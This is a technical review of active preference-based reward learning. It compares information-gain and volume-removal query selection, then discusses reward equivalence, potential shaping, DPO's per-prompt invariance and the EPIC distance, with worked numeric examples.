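# Choosing which comparisons to ask a person: information gain versus learning a reward up to behavioural equivalence

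## Learning a reward from comparisons, and choosing what to ask

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning for inferring what a person wants from their choices between pairs of behaviours. The person watches two robot motions, or reads two texts, and says which is better. From a series of these answers, a program estimates a reward function, which is a rule that scores behaviour. A robot or a language model can then act so as to score well under it. In the active version, the program also chooses which pairs to show, because people tire of answering and some pairs are far more informative than others. Researchers disagree about how it should choose because they want to use the learned reward for different purposes.

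### Why people compare

The obvious alternative, writing the reward function by hand, can be difficult. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It isn't clear how to define a good scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores highly but doesn't satisfy the person.

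The person could also show the robot what to do. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) argue that many motions are hard to demonstrate, such as moving a robot arm with many joints or driving aggressively, and that people also struggle to grade a motion with a number. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) had 15 people steer a robot arm from a keyboard, and many of them struggled. The same paper cites research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they had driven themselves, so even a skilful demonstration can mislead. People may also pay uneven attention to what matters while demonstrating. In an example from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), someone teaching a robot to carry a knife through a cluttered kitchen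 may steer well clear of the hot stove but be much less consistent about keeping the blade away from people.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can often pick the better of two language model responses when they would have trouble writing an ideal one. Comparing is also quick. Christiano and colleagues' contractors watched clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds to answer on average.

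But each answer gives at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, because it has only two possible values (Bıyık and colleagues). Ten flawless answers can therefore identify one possibility among at most 1,024 equally likely ones. Christiano and colleagues needed several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task, which took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

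Real answers fall short of the ceiling, sometimes by a lot. Bıyık and colleagues describe a car that must learn how fast its owner would like it to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. No passenger can feel the difference between 24.9 and 25.1, so if the car asks which the owner prefers, the answer is close to a coin toss. The question is wasted, even though a reliable answer would cut the range in half.

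### From a reward to an answer

A *trajectory* is one complete behaviour that a person can judge, such as a robot arm's whole motion as it carries coffee across a desk, or a language model's finished text. A designer describes each moment of a motion with a few numbers, called *features*. Merker and colleagues use four that matter in their coffee task: the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to the person, and how upright the cup is.

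The simplest reward function is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … = w · φ(s)

Here s is one moment, φ(s) is the list of its feature values and w is the list of weights. Adding the rewards of all the moments in a trajectory ξ gives its *return*, R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) is the sum of the features over the trajectory. The weight on distance to the person is large and positive if they want plenty of space, and near zero if they don't mind. The program is given the features but not the weights. For text, a reward model can take its features from the internal state of a language model, so nobody has to choose them by hand. Liu and colleagues give the length of this list as 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. Rewards need not be linear either. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks, whose parameters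 take the place of w.

To learn weights from answers, the program needs an assumption about how a person with given weights would answer. This is the *answer model*, and nearly everyone uses a version of the formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

The number β measures how closely the person's choices follow the returns. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very large β the person almost never picks the worse trajectory. When β = 1, the person picks trajectory A half the time if the two returns are equal, 80% of the time if A's return is higher by 1.39, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 2.94. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) tuned β in the simulations for *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* until about 95% of the simulated answers agreed with the true reward.

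The formula depends only on the difference between the returns. Adding 100 to every return changes no answer, so comparisons can't reveal the absolute level of a reward, however many are asked, as Liu and colleagues stress. Comparisons also can't separate the scale of the weights from β, because doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β. Bıyık and colleagues deal with this by leaving β out of their model of comparisons, which amounts to setting it to 1, and by capping the length of the weight vector at 1.

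The formula only approximates how people answer. It implies that mistakes vanish as the gap in return grows. Christiano and colleagues thought that unrealistic and assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any answer at 95%. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people become unreliable both when two items are nearly identical and when they are so different that the person has no common ground for comparing them. A method that uses the standard formula will favour the very different pairs.

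### Updating a belief

The program's *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible weights. After each answer, the program updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each possible set of weights by the probability of the answer under those weights, then rescales the results so that they total 1.

Suppose that only two rewards are possible and that the coffee task has just two features, clearance from the person and speed. Under the cautious reward, w = (1, 0), only clearance counts. Under the hasty one, w = (0, 1), only speed does. At the start each has probability 0.5. The program shows a wide detour with summed features (1.39, 0) and a straight path with (0, 1.39). A cautious person would pick the detour with probability 0.8, a hasty one with probability 0.2. The person picks the detour, and so

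P(cautious | detour) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the person also chose the detour in a second pair with the same gaps, this probability would rise to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. If they chose the straight path instead, it would return to 0.5. Multiplying like this is valid only if each answer depends on the reward and the pair shown, and not on earlier answers. The methods discussed here assume this, although a tired or bored person's answers may violate the assumption.

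*Entropy* measures the uncertainty in a belief. In bits it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the hypotheses. A belief split evenly between two hypotheses has an entropy of 1 bit, and a belief that is certain of one hypothesis has an entropy of 0. The table shows how one answer changes an even belief when the two hypotheses disagree about the pair by equal and opposite amounts.

| Gap in return under each hypothesis | Belief after the answer | Entropy left | Fall in entropy |
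|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 1.00 bit | 0.00 |
| 1.39 | 80 / 20 | 0.72 bits | 0.28 |
| 2.94 | 95 / 5 | 0.29 bits | 0.71 |

Even a 95% reliable answer is thus worth about seven tenths of a bit, and an 80% reliable one little more than a quarter.

A surprising answer can raise entropy. At 80/20, a vote for the straight path returns the belief to 50/50 and the entropy to 1 bit. The program has to choose its question before it has the answer, so it averages the remaining entropy over the possible answers. For the second pair in the example, there is a 68% chance of a vote for the detour, leaving 0.32 bits, and a 32% chance of a vote for the straight path, leaving 1 bit. The average is 0.54 bits, down 0.18 from the current 0.72. The expected fall for the first pair was 0.28, so repeating the same sort of question is already less informative.

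With a realistic number of weights, there are too many hypotheses to list. Bıyık et al. and Merker et al. instead draw a random sample of weight vectors from the belief, using a standard procedure called Metropolis-Hastings, and compute averages over the sample. This is difficult for neural networks because they have far more parameters. Christiano et al. trained several networks on different resamplings of the answers and used the spread of their predictions as a rough stand-in for a belief. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) offers a way to sample neural-network rewards more directly.

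### The loop, and where the questions come from

These pieces form a loop. The program starts with a belief, which may be flat or come from demonstrations. It scores each candidate *query*, a pair of trajectories to show the person, with an *acquisition function* and shows the pair with the best score. The person's answer updates the belief, which changes the scores, and the program chooses again. The loop ends when the program reaches its limit on questions or, in a variant by Bıyık and colleagues, when the best remaining question isn't worth the person's effort.

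An acquisition function is worth using only if it beats picking pairs at random, and it doesn't always do so. Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs on which their networks disagreed most, and found that this hurt performance on some tasks.

The program can pick candidate pairs from a fixed stock of trajectories, which is called *pool-based selection*, or construct them by optimisation, which is called *query synthesis*. Sadigh and colleagues used query synthesis for a simulated car. A car's motion follows from its starting state and its controls, so a program can search over the controls and every pair it finds will be one that the car could drive. Synthesis can find pairs that a fixed stock doesn't contain, but it takes time. In the keyboard study by Bıyık and colleagues, each new query took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the wait. For a later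 set of experiments, the researchers generated 500,000 random queries in advance, computed their features once, and had the program run through the list.

Scoring every pair in a large pool is difficult because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of trajectories. Merker and colleagues draw their queries from a training set of 30,000 trajectories, which contains about 450 million possible pairs. Nadagouda and colleagues avoid scoring every pair by calculating where the ideal pair would lie. They represent the items and the person's ideal as points in one space, centre the pair on the current best guess of that ideal, so that both answers are equally likely, and separate its two members along the direction in which the belief is most spread out. When the pair must come from existing items, such as a set of written summaries, they look for the real pair closest to the ideal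 one. Replacing each member of the ideal pair with its own nearest neighbour is risky, because the two neighbours may differ in a very different direction from the ideal pair.

Whether queries are synthesised or selected, they almost always come from a *greedy* rule, which picks the best question now and ignores those that will follow. The ideal would be a plan for the whole series, with a follow-up for every possible answer. With 1,000 candidate queries and three questions to ask, a full plan names an opening question, one follow-up for each of its two answers, and a last question for each of the four possible histories after that. That is seven choices among 1,000, or 10²¹ possible plans, while the greedy rule computes only 3,000 scores. Bıyık and colleagues cite a proof that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently as it grows, and Ellis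 and colleagues plan one step at a time for the same reason. The greedy rule can miss a question that reveals little by itself but would have made a later question much more informative.

### Uncertainty about what?

This leaves open which acquisition function to use. *CRED* (2026), which presents a method for designing both the surroundings and the trajectories of each query, lists several in current use. Some are based on the weights, some on regret (the return lost by acting on the wrong reward) and some on disagreement between predictions. They differ in which information they score highly. Suppose the coffee robot will work in a house without a laptop. The weight on distance to the laptop is still part of the person's reward, but it won't affect anything the robot does there. Should the program use a question to learn it?

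Bıyık and colleagues want to learn every parameter, so their program asks the question with the highest information gain, which is the expected reduction in the entropy of the belief over the weights. Ellis and colleagues call two rewards behaviourally equivalent when they lead to the same rankings or choices, and see no point in asking a person to tell such rewards apart. Wilde and colleagues, whose maximum-regret rule Ellis and colleagues describe, want to find the best trajectory, so they ask the question where mistaking one plausible reward for another would lose the most return. Merker and colleagues keep information gain but correct the initial belief, so that the first questions aren't used up fixing errors from careless demonstrations.

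## The case for reducing uncertainty about every parameter

Information gain replaced an older rule, volume removal, and is appealing partly because of that rule's flaws. Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal in their 2017 driving experiments, and it was still popular two years later.

### Volume removal

When the program updates its belief after an answer, the probabilities total less than 1 until it rescales them. The shortfall is the *volume* the answer removed, and the volume removal rule picks the pair whose answer is expected to remove the most volume.

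Let p be the probability that the person picks trajectory A, averaged over the whole belief. If they pick A, a volume of p remains and 1 − p is gone. If they pick B, p is gone. The expected volume removed is therefore

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is largest, at 0.5, when p = 0.5. In other words, the program looks for a question whose answer it can't predict.

That rule would be a good one for a person who never made a mistake, because every set of weights would predict one answer with certainty and the best question would rule out half of them. Sadigh and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of questions their method needs. In simulated driving, the method converged on the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively or didn't construct them.

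But people make mistakes, and p doesn't show how many to expect, because it is an average over the hypotheses. An average of 0.5 can mean either that half the hypotheses firmly predict A and half firmly predict B, or that every hypothesis predicts a coin toss. The table compares three pairs under a belief split evenly between two hypotheses.

| Probability of picking A under each hypothesis | Average, p | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
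|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.30 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

No answer about the last pair can change the belief, because each answer is equally likely under both hypotheses. Volume removal still ranks that pair equal to the first and above the second.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case of this. A person shown the same trajectory twice will pick at random whatever their weights are, so the pair gets the maximum score. Ten such questions would each halve the remaining volume, removing 99.9% of it in total, but the belief would be unchanged after rescaling.

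According to Bıyık and colleagues, volume removal worked in earlier experiments because the search for the best pair is a hard optimisation problem. A program can settle on a locally good pair before it reaches the highest-scoring one, which is useless. If they are right, a better optimiser would have made the method worse.

### Deriving information gain

With a for the answer and E for an average, the expected fall in entropy is

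IG = H(w) − E[H(w | a)]

In this form the score is awkward to compute. For every candidate pair, the program would have to update the belief under each possible answer and then measure the entropy of a distribution over many continuous weights. Bayes' rule offers a way around this. Entropy is the average of −log₂ of a probability, so the gain is the average of log₂[P(w | a) / P(w)] over weights and answers. By Bayes' rule that ratio equals P(a | w) / P(a), and so

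IG = E[log₂ P(a | w) − log₂ P(a)] = H(a) − E[H(a | w)]

Both entropies are now about the answer, which has only two possible values. The program can estimate them from M weight vectors sampled from the belief. Bıyık and colleagues' formula for a query Q is

IG(Q) ≈ (1/M) Σₐ Σ_w P(a | Q, w) log₂[ M · P(a | Q, w) / Σ_w′ P(a | Q, w′) ]

The first pair in the table provides a check, with the two hypotheses as the sample (M = 2). Answer A contributes 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, or 0.53. Answer B contributes the same, and dividing the total by M gives 0.53 bits. For two identical trajectories, every logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0, so the pair that volume removal scores highest gets the lowest possible score. Computation grows in the same way for both rules.

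### Why the questions are easier

H(a) measures the program's uncertainty about the person's answer. E[H(a | w)] measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weights they might have. A pair scores well if the program can't predict the answer but the person could give it easily.

When the car is learning its owner's merging speed, asking the owner to choose between 22 and 28 miles per hour splits the range at 25, as does the wasted question about 24.9 and 25.1. The answer is equally hard for the program to predict in both cases, but an owner who likes to merge at 23 has a clear favourite only between 22 and 28.

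A hard question already scores low because a hesitant answer carries little information, so Bıyık and colleagues didn't add a separate term for ease. But the method relies on the answer model to predict which questions are easy, and they list this dependence as its main limitation. If the model wrongly predicts that people find some kind of pair easy, the program will favour pairs of that kind. The objection by Nadagouda and colleagues that people also struggle to compare very different items therefore matters for information gain in particular.

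### Tests against volume removal

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: driving near another car, tossing a capsule into baskets, moving the arm of a Fetch robot to a goal around an obstacle, and steering an abstract linear system with six state variables. They drew 100 random reward functions and simulated a person's answers for each. After each answer they measured the cosine of the angle between the true weights and weights sampled from the belief. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way.

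Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks. The program chose from a ready-made list of pairs, but the result was the same on the three tasks where the researchers repeated the test with pairs constructed by optimisation. The cosine counts an error in any weight, even one that would not change what the robot does, so these curves show that the rule is good for learning weights without showing how much the robot's behaviour improved.

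The simulated people also picked the trajectory with the lower return less often. The table gives the average number of these wrong answers per run, first when the person had to choose and then when they could also say "about equal".

| Task | Volume removal | Information gain | Volume removal, "about equal" allowed | Information gain, "about equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
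| Driving | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Tossing | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Fetch arm | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The gap was widest in the early questions, when a wrong answer can lead to worse choices of later questions. But Bıyık and colleagues noted that information gain was only slightly better on this measure than picking pairs at random. Much of the difference in the table therefore comes from volume removal choosing hard questions, and less from information gain choosing unusually easy ones.

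The "about equal" option helped volume removal more than it helped information gain, but information gain still did better. The option adds a parameter, δ, which is the smallest difference in return that a person notices. With δ = 1, the value in these tests, someone who sees the same trajectory twice says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each copy 27% of the time. Because the three answers are not equally likely, this useless pair no longer gets the maximum score of 0.67 under volume removal, but it still scores 0.64.

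The researchers then tested both rules on people, with 15 participants for the simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions in shuffled order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each one. They rated the information gain questions as easier on all three tasks. They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart among those questions, although this difference was statistically significant only for driving and tossing.

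At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, participants watched two trajectories, each the best one for the reward learned with one of the rules. They significantly preferred the information gain trajectory on both tasks. This is better evidence than the cosine because people judged the behaviour itself. But there were only 15 participants, and the researchers had asked them to rank the features by importance beforehand to make their answers more consistent. The researchers did not run this test on the Fetch robot because finding its best trajectory would have taken too much computation.

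### Rewards that aren't weighted sums

The work above assumed a linear reward. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption. In its example, a robot plays a kind of mini-golf by controlling the speed and angle of its shot. There are eight targets, and each user gives them scores that the robot doesn't know. A linear reward in speed and angle can favour hard shots or soft ones, and left or right, but it always peaks at the edge of the range, so it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle.

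A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over whole functions. It gives similar rewards to trajectories with similar features, and its predictions are less certain for trajectories less like those the person has judged. The exact belief after a comparison is no longer a Gaussian process, so the program replaces it with the closest convenient approximation after each answer.

Information gain carries over, with the same two terms. When the program expects two trajectories to have equal rewards, Bıyık and colleagues' formula for the score in bits reduces to

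1 − √(c / (c + 2g))

Here g is the variance of the program's estimate of the difference between the two rewards, and c is about 2.18 times σ², where σ sets how noisy the person's answers are. Two identical trajectories have g = 0 and score 0. The score is 0.28 bits at g = σ² and 0.69 bits at g = 10σ². So when the program expects several pairs to tie, it picks the pair whose reward difference it is least certain about.

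Ten people taught the golf robot. Each answered 15 questions from each of three methods, plus five random questions used as a test. The Gaussian process with information gain predicted 74% of the test answers, and participants gave its best shot an average rating of 6.9 out of 9. A linear reward with information gain predicted 62%, and its best shot averaged 3.4. A Gaussian process with random questions also predicted 62%, but its best shot averaged 5.1. Fifty test answers are too few for precise percentages. Still, the linear method's low rating suggests that well-chosen questions can't make up for a model that is unable to represent the person's preference.

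In simulation, too, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them at random. However, Bıyık and colleagues report that most random trajectories are uninteresting, because the car just moves back and forth or the tossing robot misses the capsule. They therefore tested the learned rewards on a deliberately varied set of trajectories. On a test set full of uninteresting ones, they say, random questions could appear to do as well as information gain or better. The advantage over random questions thus depends partly on which trajectories are used to test the learned reward.

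The method was also slow. In Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, choosing one question from a pool of 1,000 trajectories took about 80 seconds. On a simulated swimming robot with ten features, the Gaussian process still performed worse than a linear model after 200 questions when the true reward was linear.

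### What its defenders claim

One reason to learn every parameter is that the designer may not know where the reward will be used. The designer of a coffee robot can't list every kitchen it will work in. The weight on distance to the laptop is irrelevant in a house without one, but it becomes relevant if somebody there buys a laptop. A program that has learned all the weights can then plan straight away, while one that skipped the laptop has to ask the person more questions. Choosing questions by information gain doesn't require the designer to list future kitchens or decide which mistakes would matter in them.

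Computing information gain doesn't require knowing the best behaviour either. The program needs only the two trajectories' features and a belief about the reward. Bıyık and colleagues contrast this with the regret-based method of Wilde and colleagues, which relies on a planner that can quickly find the best trajectory for any reward. In many applications, finding that trajectory means training a robot by reinforcement learning, which is too slow to do several times for each question.

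Learning broadly can help even when the aim is a single best trajectory. The 2023 paper includes a variant that always shows the trajectory currently estimated to be best and chooses only the other one. In simulated driving, the variant had lower regret at first, but plain information gain overtook it with more answers. Bıyık and colleagues think the variant neglected regions whose reward it had underestimated. The evidence is mixed, because on the swimming robot the variant stayed ahead for all 200 questions.

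A score in bits is also useful for deciding when to stop asking questions. If the designer expresses the burden of answering each question in bits, the program can subtract it from the question's information gain and stop when the result is negative for every question. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is the optimal time to stop, and say that adapting the result to volume removal isn't trivial. Merker and colleagues still use information gain in 2026.

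### What the rule lacks

Nobody in this line of work has a guarantee for choosing questions greedily by information gain. In the 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues claimed to prove that the greedy rule gets within any chosen fraction of the best possible series of questions if it can ask somewhat more of them. The later journal version has no such theorem, and there they say that information gain is *submodular* but not *adaptively submodular*. Submodular means that, when the whole series is fixed in advance, a question is worth less on average after other questions than before them. Adaptive submodularity extends this to questions chosen based on earlier answers.

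A small example shows how the extension fails. Suppose that a person cares about either the height of the cup or its speed, and the program doesn't know which, or whether they want more or less of it. The four possibilities are equally likely. Someone who cares about height gives a definite answer to a question about height, while someone who cares about speed answers at random, so the question is worth 0.5 bits. Now suppose that people who care about height tend to prefer the left-hand route, and people who care about speed the right-hand one. A question about routes reveals which feature the person cares about with 90% reliability, and is worth 0.53 bits. If the answer points to height, the value of the question about height rises from 0.5 to 0.9 bits.

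The same example is a problem for the stopping rule. With a threshold of 0.55 bits per question, neither question is worth asking, so the program stops without asking anything. Yet asking about routes and then about whichever feature the answer points to would gain 1.43 bits, above the combined threshold of 1.1. The proof of the stopping rule adds up the gains from a series of questions fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a second question that depends on the first answer.

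Volume removal has a guarantee for greedy selection, but the guarantee covers only the volume removed, and even a comparison between two identical trajectories removes a lot. Bıyık and colleagues say that the guarantee is little evidence of how well the program learns.

Questions chosen for information gain can also mislead people about what the robot has learned. With a linear reward, features that are the same in both trajectories don't affect the answer. A robot that has already learned to keep its distance from the person may therefore show them two motions that both come too close, because the motions differ usefully in height. The person may reasonably conclude that the robot has learned nothing about distance. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey that found this kind of misunderstanding.

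People differ in the smallest difference they notice, δ, so Bıyık and colleagues also ran simulations in which the program didn't know δ. The correct approach was to maximise information about the weights alone, but that takes far more computation. They instead maximised information about the weights and δ together, and accepted that this would reduce performance somewhat, since they had no interest in δ for its own sake. Ellis and colleagues make the same complaint about the weights, because some of what the program learns about them makes no difference to the behaviour anyone wants.

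## When two reward functions count as the same

Two reward functions can differ in every parameter and still lead a robot to do the same thing in every situation. Whether they count as the same depends on what the designer wants to compute from them, which might be the probability of each answer, a ranking of trajectories or just the best trajectory. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) define two rewards r₁ and r₂ as equivalent under a calculation f when f(r₁) = f(r₂). This divides all possible rewards into groups, and they call the division the *invariance partition* of f.

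The definition also applies to the answers that a program learns from. Rewards that predict the same answers form a group, and no number of questions can distinguish between them. The answers are good enough for a purpose if all the rewards in each group are equivalent for that purpose. One equivalence is *finer* than another, and the other *coarser*, if it separates every pair of rewards that the other separates and some more.

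### From the same choices to the same best trajectory

Suppose a reward function gives three trajectories, A, B and C, returns of 0, 1 and 2. The table compares it with four other reward functions. The probabilities come from the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1.

| Returns of A, B and C | Order, best first | Probability of picking the best over the second best | What the reward shares with (0, 1, 2) |
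|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | C, B, A | 0.73 | everything |
| (3, 4, 5) | C, B, A | 0.73 | choice probabilities |
| (0, 2, 4) | C, B, A | 0.88 | returns up to positive scaling |
| (0, 1, 5) | C, B, A | 0.98 | ranking |
| (1, 0, 2) | C, A, B | 0.73 | best trajectory |

Two rewards give the same choice probabilities for every pair only if their returns differ by one constant, which is 3 in the second row. Equivalence up to positive scaling also allows multiplication by a positive constant, so R′ = aR + b with a > 0. The gaps between the returns may grow or shrink, but they keep their proportions. Equivalence of rankings allows any increasing transformation. In (0, 1, 5), the gap between B and C has become four times the gap between A and B, but the order is the same. The coarsest equivalence in the table depends only on which trajectory comes first.

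Each equivalence implies the ones below it. A coarser one gives the program less to learn, but the learned reward is then good for fewer purposes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three places a robot could go. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the robot has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. It correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

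A reward function can rank trajectories correctly and still lead to the wrong action when outcomes depend on chance. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one either wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better because it earns 0.5 on average. If the win is worth only 9, the three outcomes keep the same order, but the average falls to −0.5 and the safe action is better. Positive scaling doesn't cause this problem because it also preserves the order of averages.

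### What answers can reveal

Suppose a program could ask the same questions as often as it liked. The fraction p of times that the person picks A over B would then give the gap in return exactly:

R(A) − R(B) = (1/β) ln(p / (1 − p))

With β = 1, if a person prefers one trajectory to another 73% of the time, its return is higher by 1, and if they prefer it 88% of the time, its return is higher by 2. If the program knows β, comparisons of complete trajectories therefore reveal all the returns up to one additive constant, as Skalse and colleagues prove. If it doesn't know β, the scale of the returns also remains unknown, because the answers can't separate β from the scale of the reward.

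A person who never makes a mistake reveals only the ranking, since p is always 0 or 1. With unlimited questions, a program can therefore learn more from people who make mistakes. In the risky-action example, a person with β = 1 who compares the win with the safe outcome picks the safe one about 17 times in a million if the win is worth 11, and 123 times in a million if it is worth 9. A program could not tell these rates apart with any realistic number of questions. At β = 0.1 the person makes far more mistakes, and the rates are 25% and 29%, which a program could tell apart by repeating the question a couple of thousand times.

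Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the mistakes. A real program asks a few dozen questions and seldom repeats one, so its estimates of the gap sizes come mostly from the formula it assumes for the mistakes. A more direct way to learn the gap sizes is to ask about gambles, such as whether the person would take the safe outcome over an even chance of the win or the loss. Error-free answers to all such questions determine the returns up to positive scaling and an added constant.

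### Potential shaping

Knowing every return still leaves the reward for each step undetermined, because different step rewards can add up to the same total. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described the most important case. Let Φ(s) be any number attached to a state s, called its *potential*. *Potential shaping* adds to the reward for a step from s to s′ the amount

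γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Setting it to 1 weights all steps equally, as in the returns above.

Suppose γ = 1 and the coffee robot's potential is minus its distance from the table in metres. The robot starts 4 metres away. A direct route takes it to 2 metres and then to the table, so shaping adds 2 + 2 = 4. A detour takes it to 5 metres, then 3 metres, then the table, so shaping adds −1 + 2 + 3 = 4. Every route from that start to the table gains 4 points, so shaping changes neither the best route nor a person's choice between two such routes.

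Over T steps, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, and the added rewards sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term is 0 if the trajectory ends in a terminal state with potential 0, and it approaches 0 as the trajectory gets longer if γ is below 1. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which no action can change because it depends only on the starting state.

Shaping therefore preserves the best *policy* (the rule that picks an action in each state) in every environment. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows the converse, that any other change to the reward, except positive scaling, can make the learned policy suboptimal in some environment. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of hand-designed bonuses to such changes. If the designer rewards the robot for each metre it moves towards the table but doesn't penalise it for moving away, the robot can accumulate unlimited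 reward by going back and forth.

Comparisons of complete trajectories can detect shaping only when the two trajectories start in states with different potentials. For example, a person might prefer trajectories that start in the kitchen to ones that start in the hall. This preference is information about the reward, and information gain counts it, but the robot can't choose where it starts, so it will act the same either way.

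Short clips reveal more than complete trajectories, because they stop partway and the potential of the last state still counts. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of clips of every length, with a known β, determine the reward of every possible step. But methods usually compare clips of equal length, and Knox and colleagues point out that such comparisons can't reveal a constant added to the reward for every step. That constant matters if the robot can finish early. A robot that gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal will hurry, but if 2 is added to each step's reward, it gets +1 per step and will avoid the goal for as long as it can.

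Comparisons can't reveal the reward for steps that the robot can't reach in the source domain, where the program asks its questions. Two rewards can therefore be equivalent there but lead to different behaviour in the target domain, where the robot will use what it learned. Demonstrations leave more ambiguity, because a policy depends only on the average reward of each action. An action that earns 10 or −10 with equal probability looks the same as one that always earns 0. In a kitchen where the bad outcome happens 90% of the time, the first action averages −8 and the second still averages 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that data with this ambiguity can leave the reward almost unconstrained wherever the target domain behaves differently from the source domain. Comparisons of trajectories avoid this particular ambiguity, because the person sees the outcomes and judges them directly.

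### A constant for each prompt

When people compare texts, both responses usually answer the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent if

r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x)

where x is the prompt and y the response. One reward might score every answer to a medical question 10 points higher than the other does. Both responses in a pair get the same 10 points, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same choice.

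The 10 points make no difference to training either. Developers commonly train a language model to earn a high reward while a penalty keeps it close to a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this training. The penalty is a number α times the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The best policy under this penalty is

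π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / α) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x) / α), which cancels.

For example, suppose the reference model gives a careful response 20% of the time and a glib one 80% of the time, with rewards of 2 and 0 and α = 1. The numerators are 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 and 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8, so the trained model gives the careful response 65% of the time. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves this at 65%, but doubling the original rewards to 4 and 0 raises it to 93%. Multiplying rewards by a positive constant doesn't change a robot's best trajectory, but here it changes behaviour unless the developer multiplies α by the same constant. For this kind of training, two reward functions should therefore count as the same only if they differ by a constant for each prompt.

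Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every group of equivalent rewards contains one of the form α log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). This lets them fit the language model to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. *From r to Q* (2024) extends the equivalence to potential shaping over *tokens*, the word fragments that make up a model's text. This applies when the two responses start from the same prompt and both are complete.

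### Measuring the distance: EPIC

Two learned rewards will almost never be exactly equivalent, so researchers need to measure how far apart they are. Ellis and colleagues choose questions using such measures, including EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), by Gleave and colleagues. EPIC is zero when two rewards differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling. Such rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and γ.

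The calculation begins by removing any shaping. It replaces the reward for each step with a *canonical* reward:

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action taken, S and S′ are independent random states, and A is a random action. Suppose there are two equally likely states, "near" with potential 2 and "far" with potential 0, that γ = 1, and that the reward consists only of shaping. A step from far to near gives a reward of 2. The average reward is −1 for steps out of near, 1 for steps out of far, and 0 over all steps. The canonical reward for the step from far to near is 2 + (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0, which is correct because the original reward was only shaping.

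The program then samples steps from a *coverage distribution* chosen by the designer and computes the Pearson correlation between the two canonical rewards. The distance is

√((1 − correlation) / 2)

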